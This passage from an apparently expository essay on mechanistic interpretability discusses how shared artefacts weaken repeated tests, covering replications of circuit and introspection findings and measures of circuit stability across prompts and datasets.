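Adding templates reduces sampling error, but not errors that affect every template in the same way. The standard way to address such errors is *robustness analysis*, which the biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 for mathematical models of populations, all of which contain false simplifications. He argued that if several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. He described truth as "the intersection of independent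 lies". In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurement and experiment, where a result is robust if several independent methods produce it. He also warned that robustness can be illusory, because methods that look different may share an unnoticed assumption.

How much agreement supports a claim therefore depends on how independently the tests can go wrong. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, define this independence as having few shared reasons for being unreliable. They distinguish it from a second kind of variety, testing different predictions of the same hypothesis. Paraphrasing a prompt tests different predictions, since a general claim about a mechanism implies something about each paraphrase. But if the researcher analyses every paraphrase with the same tool, the tests share the type of ablation, the measure of success, any approximations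 and the code. For example, if zero ablation makes an irrelevant head look important on one paraphrase, it will probably do so on the others.

### A worked calculation

Bayes' theorem can put rough numbers on this. Suppose a researcher gives a mechanistic claim a 20% chance of being true before testing it. A true claim passes each test with probability 0.9, and a false one with probability 0.3. If the tests are independent and the claim passes all five, the probability that it is true becomes

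$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9^5}{0.2 \times 0.9^5 + 0.8 \times 0.3^5} \approx 0.98.$$

Now suppose there is a 25% chance that a false claim rests on an artefact of the tool that makes it pass all five tests. Otherwise it passes each test independently with probability 0.3, as before. A false claim's chance of passing all five rises from about 0.002 to $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.3^5 \approx 0.252$, and the result becomes

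$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9^5}{0.2 \times 0.9^5 + 0.8 \times 0.252} \approx 0.37.$$

The lack of independence explains only part of the drop. The artefact also raises a false claim's probability of passing any single test from 0.3 to 0.475. A fairer comparison gives each test its own 25% risk of an artefact, as if the researcher had used five unrelated tools.

| Tests passed | No artefacts | Separate artefact risk for each test | One artefact risk shared by all tests |
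|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.26 |

The individual tests are equally good in the last two columns, but passing five tests brings the probability to 0.86 in one column and 0.37 in the other. Five paraphrases run through one tool are weak evidence, and running five more would not help.

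When the tests share a risk of the same artefact, the probability that the claim is true starts to fall after the third pass. A true claim still has a 10% chance of failing each test, whereas a false claim affected by the artefact always passes, so a long unbroken record increasingly suggests an artefact. This depends partly on the assumption that the artefact affects only false claims. If it were just as likely to make a true claim pass every test, the probability after five passes would be 0.41 instead of 0.37, and after a very long run it would return to its starting value of 0.2.

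After five passes with one tool, a sixth pass with the same tool lowers the probability from 0.37 to 0.35. A single pass with a different tool that the artefact cannot affect raises it to 0.64. The 25% risk is an invented figure, and the true risk will differ between tools. But even a 5% risk leaves the probability at 0.74 after five passes, short of 0.98.

### When varied evidence is weaker

Varied evidence sometimes confirms a hypothesis less strongly than repeated evidence from one source, even when other things are equal. This contradicts what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence always confirms more strongly, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this in 2002 and 2003 with a Bayesian model in which an unreliable instrument gives its reports at random. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable,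 in which case it always reports the truth. If it is unreliable, it gives a positive report 20% of the time, whatever the truth is. Two positive reports from the same instrument then multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 7.25, while one positive report from each of two such instruments multiplies them by only about 5.1. An instrument that reports at random seldom gives two positives in a row, so the agreement suggests that this one is reliable, which makes both of its reports more credible.

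This result depends mostly on the assumption of randomness. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, assumes instead that an unreliable source is biased and errs in the same direction every time, so a second report from the same instrument adds nothing. With the same numbers, two reports from one instrument raise the odds by a factor of 2.25, while reports from two instruments still raise them by a factor of about 5.1. This version fits most interpretability tools better, because a flawed type of ablation tends to produce the same error each time. Claveau still found exceptions to the thesis when he allowed sources to be partly independent, but only where they were at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

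Claveau and Grenier then combined biased sources with hypotheses that make several predictions, and found exceptions even with good sources. In one example, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.50 and the source is 75% likely to be reliable. Each prediction comes true only a third of the time if the hypothesis is true, and almost never if it is false. One positive report raises the hypothesis's probability to 0.79, but a second positive report from the same source, on a different prediction, lowers it to 0.67. Two such rare predictions are unlikely to both come true, so bias in the source becomes the better explanation for the reports. The same effect lowers the values in the last column of the table above, and the set-up resembles running several paraphrases through one tool.

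Testing a second prediction was worse than retesting the first in 28% of the model's possible settings when the reports shared a source of error, and in 18% when they did not. By contrast, replacing a fully shared source of error with fully independent ones strengthened the evidence in every setting, though there were exceptions at intermediate degrees of independence. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb. *Variety of Evidence* (2020) is more favourable. It defines variety through entropy and finds that the thesis holds in many of its models. On either account, a second tool looks like a better choice than a sixth paraphrase.

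### The greater-than mechanism with a different tool

A replication in interpretability can change either the tool or the model and keep the other fixed. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, changes the tool. It revisits a 2023 study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible completion is a two-digit number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons in the MLP blocks that work together to promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

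Goodfire used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to predict the MLP blocks' outputs from their inputs, using a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Goodfire's transcoder had 49,152 features per layer and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text.

The researchers chose features from a single prompt, the one about 1711, by taking the 16 with the most influence on each of the ten highest-scoring answers, or 160 before removing duplicates. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt, one for each starting year, and calculated how much each feature promoted or suppressed each possible answer. Hanna and colleagues had done the same calculation for neurons.

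Several of the most influential features did promote larger numbers, and some were also active before large numbers in prices and percentages. But the details differed from the original:

- One of the top features promoted high years, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It could promote 62 after a starting year of 90.
- Another affected the answer only when the starting year was exactly 11, more like an entry in a look-up table than a comparison.
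- A third promoted even numbers after odd starting years. It ranked sixth of 146 features for the answer "20", and nothing in the original account clearly corresponds to it.

The replication supports the broad claim that the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small contain something that favours later years, because two quite different ways of dividing up the same computation both found it. The support for the finer claim, that individual parts compare the answer with the starting year, is much weaker. The differences between the two results don't refute that claim, though, because Goodfire changed both the way of dividing up the computation and the number of prompts. Hanna and colleagues combined statistics over many prompts, whereas Goodfire selected features from one. The feature that responds only to 11 may be there just because that prompt contained 11. Goodfire suggests that other prompts would turn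 up similar narrow features, and that combining prompts might remove some distractors and produce a cleaner circuit.

The transcoder is also an imperfect copy of the MLP blocks, with a token accuracy of 59%, so some of the odd features may belong to the transcoder and not to GPT-2 small. Selecting features on many prompts would partly separate these explanations. Ablating the features would also help, since Goodfire's evidence consists of calculated contributions. The two studies used the same formula for those contributions, so they are not fully independent. Goodfire notes that the formula was developed for transformers and may not transfer directly to transcoders.

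### Introspection in other models

The other replication concerns Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey made a concept vector by recording the model's activations when it was asked to talk about the word, then subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its network, added the vector to the residual stream, and asked whether the model detected a thought and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the word.

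Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With no injection, none of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials. Lindsey claims only that models can notice an injected concept in some circumstances, so the absence of false alarms matters more than the success rate. A 20% rate would be poor support for a claim about what usually happens. He acknowledges using only one or a few prompt templates per experiment. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

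An independent researcher then tried the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest openly available model of that generation, and got no successes in 400 trials. The researcher injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths. The injections were at layer 84 of 126, about two-thirds of the way through the model, because that depth had worked best in Opus 4.1. Weak injections had no visible effect, and strong ones made the model repeat the concept in garbled text. Injections at layers 70, 90 and 100 also produced no successes.

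In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested the same model at eight layers with 821 concepts, including Lindsey's 50, and got a different result. The best layer was 30, only a quarter of the way through the model. On its own, the result above looks like a failure to replicate.

| | Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Llama 3.1 405B (independent attempt) | Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) |
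|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 50 | 2 | 821 |
| Best layer, or layers tried | About two-thirds through | 70, 84, 90 and 100 of 126 | 30 of 126 |
| Reported an injection and named the concept | About 20% | 0% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 100 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 50 |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Lederman and Mahowald counted only coherent answers, accepted loosely related words as correct, and did not require the model to report the injection before naming the concept. In their tests, the model reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent answers at layer 30 but only 4.3% at layer 70. At layer 80 it named the right concept 0.7% of the time, which would mean fewer than three successes in 400 trials even by their looser standard. The independent attempt therefore tested where there was almost no effect to detect. It also used only two concepts, a very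 small sample. If success depended entirely on the concept, two random concepts would both fail about three times in four even at layer 30.

The failed attempt is therefore very little evidence about Llama and no evidence against the claim about Opus 4.1. It does show that the best depth can differ between models, so a replication has to search for it again. A "no" answer also doesn't rule out an internal signal. Lederman and Mahowald found that on trials where the models coherently denied an injection, the probability of "yes" relative to "no", as read from the middle layers, was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Later layers then suppressed it.

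Lederman and Mahowald's positive result also changes what needs explaining. "Apple" made up 74.8% of the wrong guesses from Qwen3-235B, the other model in the study, and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models detected the content of the injected thought, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it. When the researchers stopped injecting before Qwen began to answer, it detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less, especially for injections in later layers. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that correct naming comes mostly from the injection pushing the model to talk about the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-authored, also cites this work as evidence that detection and identification are separable.

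Changing the wording of the question also raised doubts about detection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as that it had received one itself. Even at layer 30 and the highest injection strength, where the original question did better than any control, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a further test in which models that reproduced the detection result could not reliably distinguish an injection from a matched change to the input.

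Lederman and Mahowald had to withdraw one of their own conclusions for similar reasons. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported that at some layers the detection rate was much higher when the prompt asked about the model itself than when it asked about another model. They took this gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own states. But the prompt about another model was also much longer. When they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, the detection rate fell to about the same level. Some of the gap remained when they used a short prompt about another model, though they are now less confident about what it means. Testing more than their 821 concepts would not have revealed the problem, because every trial used the same two prompts.

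## Recurrence across inputs and wordings

Testing more prompts adds little if the prompts all resemble one another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, when they tried to learn what single neurons represent in the final layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences that activated it most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels were about somebody taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

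Each of these patterns looked convincing by itself. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, however, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average, and random directions in the activation space looked just as meaningful as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the layout of that space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be alike, so the sentences furthest in any direction have something in common. Testing neuron 221 on more Quora questions would only have reinforced the conclusion that it was about songs.

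How closely a circuit matches the full model can similarly depend on the test inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small behaves least like the full model. They tried a million pairs of clean and corrupted sentences. The KL divergence between circuit and model averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64 on the worst pair, and the worst pairs often involved giving someone a kiss or a necklace. They guess that parts of the model outside the circuit do little in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones. The circuit for the greater-than task did better, with a worst divergence of 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's even on its ten worst pairs. The IOI test was harsher than the original one, because the corrupted sentence could differ from the clean one in its object and place as well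 as its names. But the dataset contained only eight objects, so other objects might have produced worse results.

### How a circuit inherits variation from its inputs

Both examples concern particular inputs. Méloux and colleagues measure how much circuits vary in general, treating the search for a circuit as a three-step statistical estimate.

1. *Score each edge on each input.* The researcher patches one edge with its value from a corrupted version of the input and records the change in the output. Call this $s(e, x_i)$ for edge $e$ and input $x_i$.
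2. *Average the scores over the dataset.* The quantity of interest is the edge's average effect over every input that belongs to the task. Nobody can test them all, so the researcher uses the average over $n$ inputs, $\hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e, x_i)$.
3. *Select a circuit.* A selection rule, such as a cut-off on the average score, turns the list of averages into a set of edges.

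Results vary from the first step, scoring the edges. Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge scores for GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score was typically about half its mean. Exact patching in a fixed network has no measurement error, so this variation comes from the inputs and the corrupted versions paired with them. Some edges matter more on some prompts than on others. EAP, the simpler form of the EAP-IG approximation, added more noise, and the standard deviation of its scores often exceeded the mean.

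Averaging scores over inputs reduces the variation, but selecting edges with a cut-off can bring it back. Suppose that an edge's true average is 5% above the cut-off and that its scores have a standard deviation equal to their mean. With 100 inputs, the measured average has a standard error of 10%, so the edge falls below the cut-off in about one dataset in three. With exact scores, whose standard deviation is half as large, it falls below in about one in six. A small change in the edge's estimated importance can therefore remove it from a published circuit. A circuit with many edges near the cut-off will change considerably from dataset to dataset.

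Circuits also vary with the analysis settings. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They compared the most central of the seven resulting circuits with each of the other six, and the Jaccard index ranged from 0.09 to 0.57, where 1 means identical circuits.

### Resampled, fresh and reworded prompts

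Méloux and colleagues tested how much the final circuits vary with the data by repeating the EAP-IG search on bootstrap resamples, newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. A bootstrap resample is a random draw from the original dataset, with replacement and usually of the same size, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 for bootstrap resamples, 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

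Reshuffling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewriting the prompts did, which seems odd. The averages don't all cover the same tasks. The paraphrase average leaves out subject-verb agreement, in which the model picks the verb form that matches a noun. The other two averages include it, with a perfect score of 1.00 for GPT-2 small, whose circuit for that task had a single edge. But the gap widens when the comparison is limited to the five model-task pairs that all three tests share.

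| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh data | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts. That could explain a difference between paraphrases and bootstrap resamples, especially if the paraphrases kept the same names and objects. It doesn't explain the result for fresh data. Statisticians use the bootstrap to imitate the variation that new samples of the same size would produce, so the first two columns ought to be similar.

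The faithfulness results suggest that the runs differed in some other way. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for the fresh-data circuits. With the default settings, the circuit for this task had seven edges and an error of 65%, which matches the bootstrap runs. The fresh-data circuits must have been quite different, and were probably larger. On greater-than, though, the errors were similar in all three tests and the bootstrap overlaps were still the lowest. The table therefore doesn't show that rewording is a milder test than resampling. To settle that, both tests would need to use the same starting data, number of prompts and circuit size.

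Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They describe the 0.8 threshold as a tentative suggestion. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. In their own bootstrap results, only the circuit with a single edge passes, and the next best scores 0.69.

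A fixed threshold is also stricter for small circuits. If two seven-edge circuits differ by one swapped edge, they share six of their eight distinct edges and score 0.75, which fails. The same swap in a 20-edge circuit gives 0.90, which passes.

### Why another study found higher overlaps

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report much more consistent circuits. They also used EAP-IG, in the CircuitKIT software library, and tested six models on IOI and greater-than. For each of the twelve model-task combinations, they found one circuit per analysis seed, using three seeds that each selected a different random sample of prompts. The mean Jaccard index ranged from 0.80 to 0.92.

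Most of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing these figures with the bootstrap results, although separate random samples are closer to fresh datasets. Both studies tested GPT-2 small on IOI and Llama-3.2-1B on both tasks. Across these three cases, the average overlap is 0.81 for CircuitKIT, 0.83 for Méloux and colleagues' fresh data (the right column of the table) and 0.49 for their bootstrap.

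The overlap scores are also partly due to chance, because the circuits are so large. CircuitKIT counted nodes (heads and MLP blocks) instead of edges, and its circuit for Llama-3.2-1B kept 371 of the model's 528 nodes. Two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.54, compared with about 0.0003 for random 20-edge circuits in GPT-2 small. If the scores are rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is identity, the 0.83 for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI drops to about 0.64, while the scores for small edge circuits hardly change.

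The circuits look less consistent when compared by the nodes they omit. A Jaccard index of 0.83 means that two such circuits share about 337 of their 371 nodes. Each circuit omits 157 nodes, and about 123 of these are the same in both, so the Jaccard index of the omitted sets is only 0.64.

Counting nodes probably also raises the overlap, since a head can stay in a circuit while the edges into and out of it change. We can't tell from the two studies by how much, because CircuitKIT's circuits both consist of nodes and are very large. Identifying 70% of the model as the circuit is a weak claim. For IOI in Google's Gemma-2-2B, CircuitKIT's circuit had an overlap of 0.81 across seeds but performed only 1.2 times as well as a random set of nodes of the same size.

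### Noise or several mechanisms?

Low overlap between circuits may occur because the search is noisy, or because the model handles different prompts in different ways, so that samples with different mixes of prompts lead to different circuits. For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the overlaps between bootstrap circuits sometimes clustered around several values instead of one. This pattern is consistent with several distinct circuits, but a few edges near the cut-off could also produce it.

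Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding, in one dataset. In entity binding, the model reads, for example, that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then has to say what box D contains. They found a circuit for each task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the top 5% of edges, and a third circuit from the mixed dataset, which was half addition and half entity binding.

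| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit failed on the other task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two. Yet the mixed circuit was about as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding and 2% in neither. The faithfulness scores don't reveal that this one circuit contains two mechanisms, so a researcher who had labelled the whole dataset as a single task would have had no reason to suspect it.

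The same thing can happen within a real task. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) observed that few researchers had tested circuits on prompts outside the format used to find them, and that most comparisons were qualitative. Rai and colleagues tested this systematically by writing 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and checking whether a circuit found on one variant stayed faithful on another. They counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded what sampling noise in the test prompts could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither.

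One-way transfer doesn't necessarily mean the mechanisms are separate. A circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two didn't work for adding three, as one would expect if the harder problem requires everything the easier one does and more. The seven pairs with no transfer are better evidence of distinct mechanisms, and all came from IOI and entity binding. On sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern, every circuit transferred to every variant.

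Jaccard overlap predicted these differences poorly. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. The chance level for circuits of this size is about 0.03, so two circuits can share far more edges than expected by chance and still fail to explain the model's behaviour on each other's prompts.

### Grouping the inputs first

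Rai and colleagues propose grouping the inputs before searching for circuits, an approach they call Data-driven Circuit Discovery. They score every edge on every input and keep, for each input, the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress each set into 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group inputs with similar numbers. Then they run an ordinary circuit search within each group.

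On a GPT-2 small dataset that mixed IOI with sequence completion, the method produced seven groups, each containing examples of only one task. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, 87% to 100% of examples fell into a group made up mostly of their own variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

A clustering algorithm will return groups even if none exist, so Rai and colleagues also split the same data at random and searched for a circuit in each part. In four of the seven pairs, the circuits from the clustered groups separated the variants clearly, with each circuit faithful to its own variant. Random splits produced a visible boundary in two pairs. For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting. The researchers also had to supply the number of groups for variants of the same task, because their automatic criterion produced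 too many. They treat the groups as hypotheses for further testing, which seems right because the groups depend on the same approximate scores that make circuits unstable.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about IOI with a different method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They trace a circuit from a single run of the model, without patching. Starting from the heads that directly affect the answer, they work out what made each head attend where it did. To do this, they split earlier components' outputs to the residual stream into *signals*, each being one component's contribution along one direction. They remove the most influential signals until the head's attention falls below a threshold, then repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals.

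They traced many IOI prompts in this way and clustered the circuits by overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families according to whether the answer is the second name, as in "John and Mary … John", or the first, as in "Mary and John … John". The 15 different wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording instead. So one can't know in advance which changes to a prompt will matter. A researcher who tested GPT-2 small on all 15 wordings but kept the names in one order would find high recurrence and miss the other family of circuits.

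Head 9.9 copies the name in both families, but it receives very different signals in each. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to the match. This can't work when the answer comes first, and the model then relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. The mechanism therefore recurs across name orders if one counts only the head, but not if one also counts the signals feeding it, some of which change.

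In mGPT, a multilingual model, largely the same components performed indirect object identification (IOI) in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Some signals were specific to a language, so the circuits still clustered by language within each name order. More distantly related languages had less similar circuits, though this correlation is based on only six pairs of languages.

A language model wrote the labels for the signals, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals had a label that passed a statistical test against random text. The clustering didn't use the labels, so the difference between the two name orders doesn't depend on them. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences between the same two orders using SAE features. Since two such different tools both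 found a difference, it is unlikely to be an artefact of either.

### What a consensus rule does to a mixture

Suppose a model uses heads A and B on 70% of a task's inputs and heads A and C on the other 30%. The recurrences are 1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for C, so a consensus rule with $P = 0.5$ returns A and B. This result omits the second mechanism, even though it produced the answer on 30% of the inputs.

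Repeating the analysis on new data would not reveal the loss. In a fresh sample of 100 inputs, the chance that C appears in at least half of the per-input circuits is below one in 10,000, and so is the chance that B appears in fewer than half. The rule would therefore return A and B almost every time. The consensus circuit would have a mean Jaccard index of almost exactly 1 across datasets, well above a threshold of 0.8. This stability would be genuine, because the model's behaviour on the majority of inputs is stable.

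The per-input circuits contain an ambiguous sign of the problem. Two random inputs use the same mechanism 58% of the time, in which case their circuits are identical and score 1. Otherwise their circuits share only head A and score 1/3, so the average is 0.72. A single mechanism with a noisy search could give the same average. For example, B and C might both be active on every input and do the same job, with the search keeping one of them at random.

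To tell these cases apart, the researcher can check whether the choice between B and C depends on some property of the input. If C appears whenever the answer comes first in the sentence, and appears again when the researcher analyzes the same prompts with another method, then the model has two mechanisms. If repeating the analysis on the same prompt sometimes gives B and sometimes C, the search is causing the difference. Once the inputs are grouped by the relevant property, the consensus rule correctly returns A and B for one group and A and C for the other.

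Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would keep all three heads, but it would merge the two mechanisms into one circuit, as averaging did in Rai and colleagues' mixed dataset. It would also admit any component that appears in 30% of the circuits by error.

In practice the minority can be much smaller than 30%. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether IOI circuits reproduce GPT-2 small's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The test allowed only two answers, so a mistake always meant choosing the repeated name. With mean ablation, the circuits matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

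Zhang and colleagues recovered missing parts of Wang and colleagues' circuit by making 63 additions, each consisting of one head at one position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of matched size did worse. The model made only 225 mistakes on these prompts (0.9%), so components that matter mainly for mistakes would be unlikely to pass any ordinary consensus threshold.

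The rarity of mistakes does not fully explain the gap. Mistakes made up 38% of the examples that Zhang and colleagues used to find a circuit in Gemma-2-2B for ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions. A circuit with 1% of the edges still reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Models often make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a slight distortion can then change which one the model chooses. Comparing right and wrong answers with equally narrow margins reduced several of the gaps on the science questions, but a gap remained for every IOI circuit.

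### What stability predicts about behaviour

If low recurrence reflects how the model works, it might help predict where the model will fail. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) tests this idea. A model that has learned a general method for addition should use it for numbers of any length, whereas one that has learned a separate method for each length will eventually fail at some length.

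Sun avoids choosing a cut-off by using the full list of edge scores. For each subtask, an edge's score is the average change in performance when that edge is ablated. The similarity of two subtasks is the Spearman rank correlation between their edge scores, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The stability of a task is the average correlation over pairs of its subtasks, with common subtasks weighted more heavily. A model can therefore score well even if it treats a rare kind of input quite differently.

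In the main experiment, Gemma-2-2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks. At a correlation threshold of 0.4, they all formed a single group, so they evidently had much in common. At 0.6, they split into about five groups. Problems with the longer number first fell into a different group from problems with the longer number second, although the order doesn't change the sum. The model was also more accurate with the longer number first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy also dropped sharply between some neighbouring subtasks in different groups, such as adding two six-digit numbers and adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one.

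Sun also found that asking Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to reason step by step about sports questions raised both their accuracy and the stability of their circuits. This is weaker evidence because the subtasks were random fifths of the dataset, so the comparison measures how much the scores vary between samples, as Sun acknowledges. These results are all correlations in a few models and tasks, and Sun describes the link between unstable circuits and failures as potentially causal.

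An experiment with logical expressions shows why high stability isn't always desirable. Sun gave phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, expressions containing "True", "False" and logical operators, with and without parentheses. If the only operator is "not", parentheses can't change the answer, so there is no reason to process the two versions differently. Phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits for them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses. With both "not" and "and", parentheses can change the answer, because "not (False and False)" is true while "not False and False" is false. The circuits again differed, but accuracy stayed about the same. Requiring one circuit for both versions would have correctly flagged a fault in the first case, but would have wrongly counted against the model in the second, where the parentheses can matter.

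## When different circuits count as the same mechanism

Overlap scores compare circuits part by part, so they can miss that two circuits with few shared parts work the same way, or that two with all the same parts work differently. Head 9.9, for example, copies the name whichever order the names come in, but relies on different signals for each order. A researcher therefore has to decide what makes two findings the same mechanism before counting how often a mechanism recurs.

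### Three criteria of sameness

Researchers use three criteria, often without saying which.

- *Same parts.* The two circuits share most of their components or edges.
- *Same function on transfer.* A circuit found under one condition also reproduces the model's behaviour under another.
- *Interchangeable representations.* A value that the network computes under one condition can replace the corresponding value under another, and the output changes just as it would if the two values meant the same thing.

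Different circuits can compute the same function through different intermediate steps. The exclusive-or function (XOR), for example, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, x and y, is 1. Suppose a network can compute it by two routes. Route P computes "x or y" and "x and y", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Route Q computes "x but not y" and "y but not x", and outputs 1 if either is true.

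| x, y | P: x or y | P: x and y | Q: x but not y | Q: y but not x | Answer by either route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The routes share no intermediate step, so they are different mechanisms by the first criterion, but they count as the same by the second because both give the right answer on all four inputs.

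To apply the third criterion, we run the network on (1, 0) but overwrite the first intermediate value with the one it has on (0, 1). In route P that value is 1 on both inputs, so the answer stays 1, but in route Q it drops from 1 to 0, and so does the answer. The two values therefore carry different information. If we had swapped only the final answers, P and Q would have looked identical, so this criterion depends on where in the computation we swap.

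Conversely, two circuits can have different parts but interchangeable representations. This happens if two heads write the same direction into the residual stream and each circuit contains a different one.

### When several explanations all pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether only one explanation ever passes the field's tests. They call such an explanation *identifiable*, a term from statistics. Two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

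One study trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to run every possible circuit on its own, and 85 circuits got every answer right. The researchers then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when values were swapped between inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

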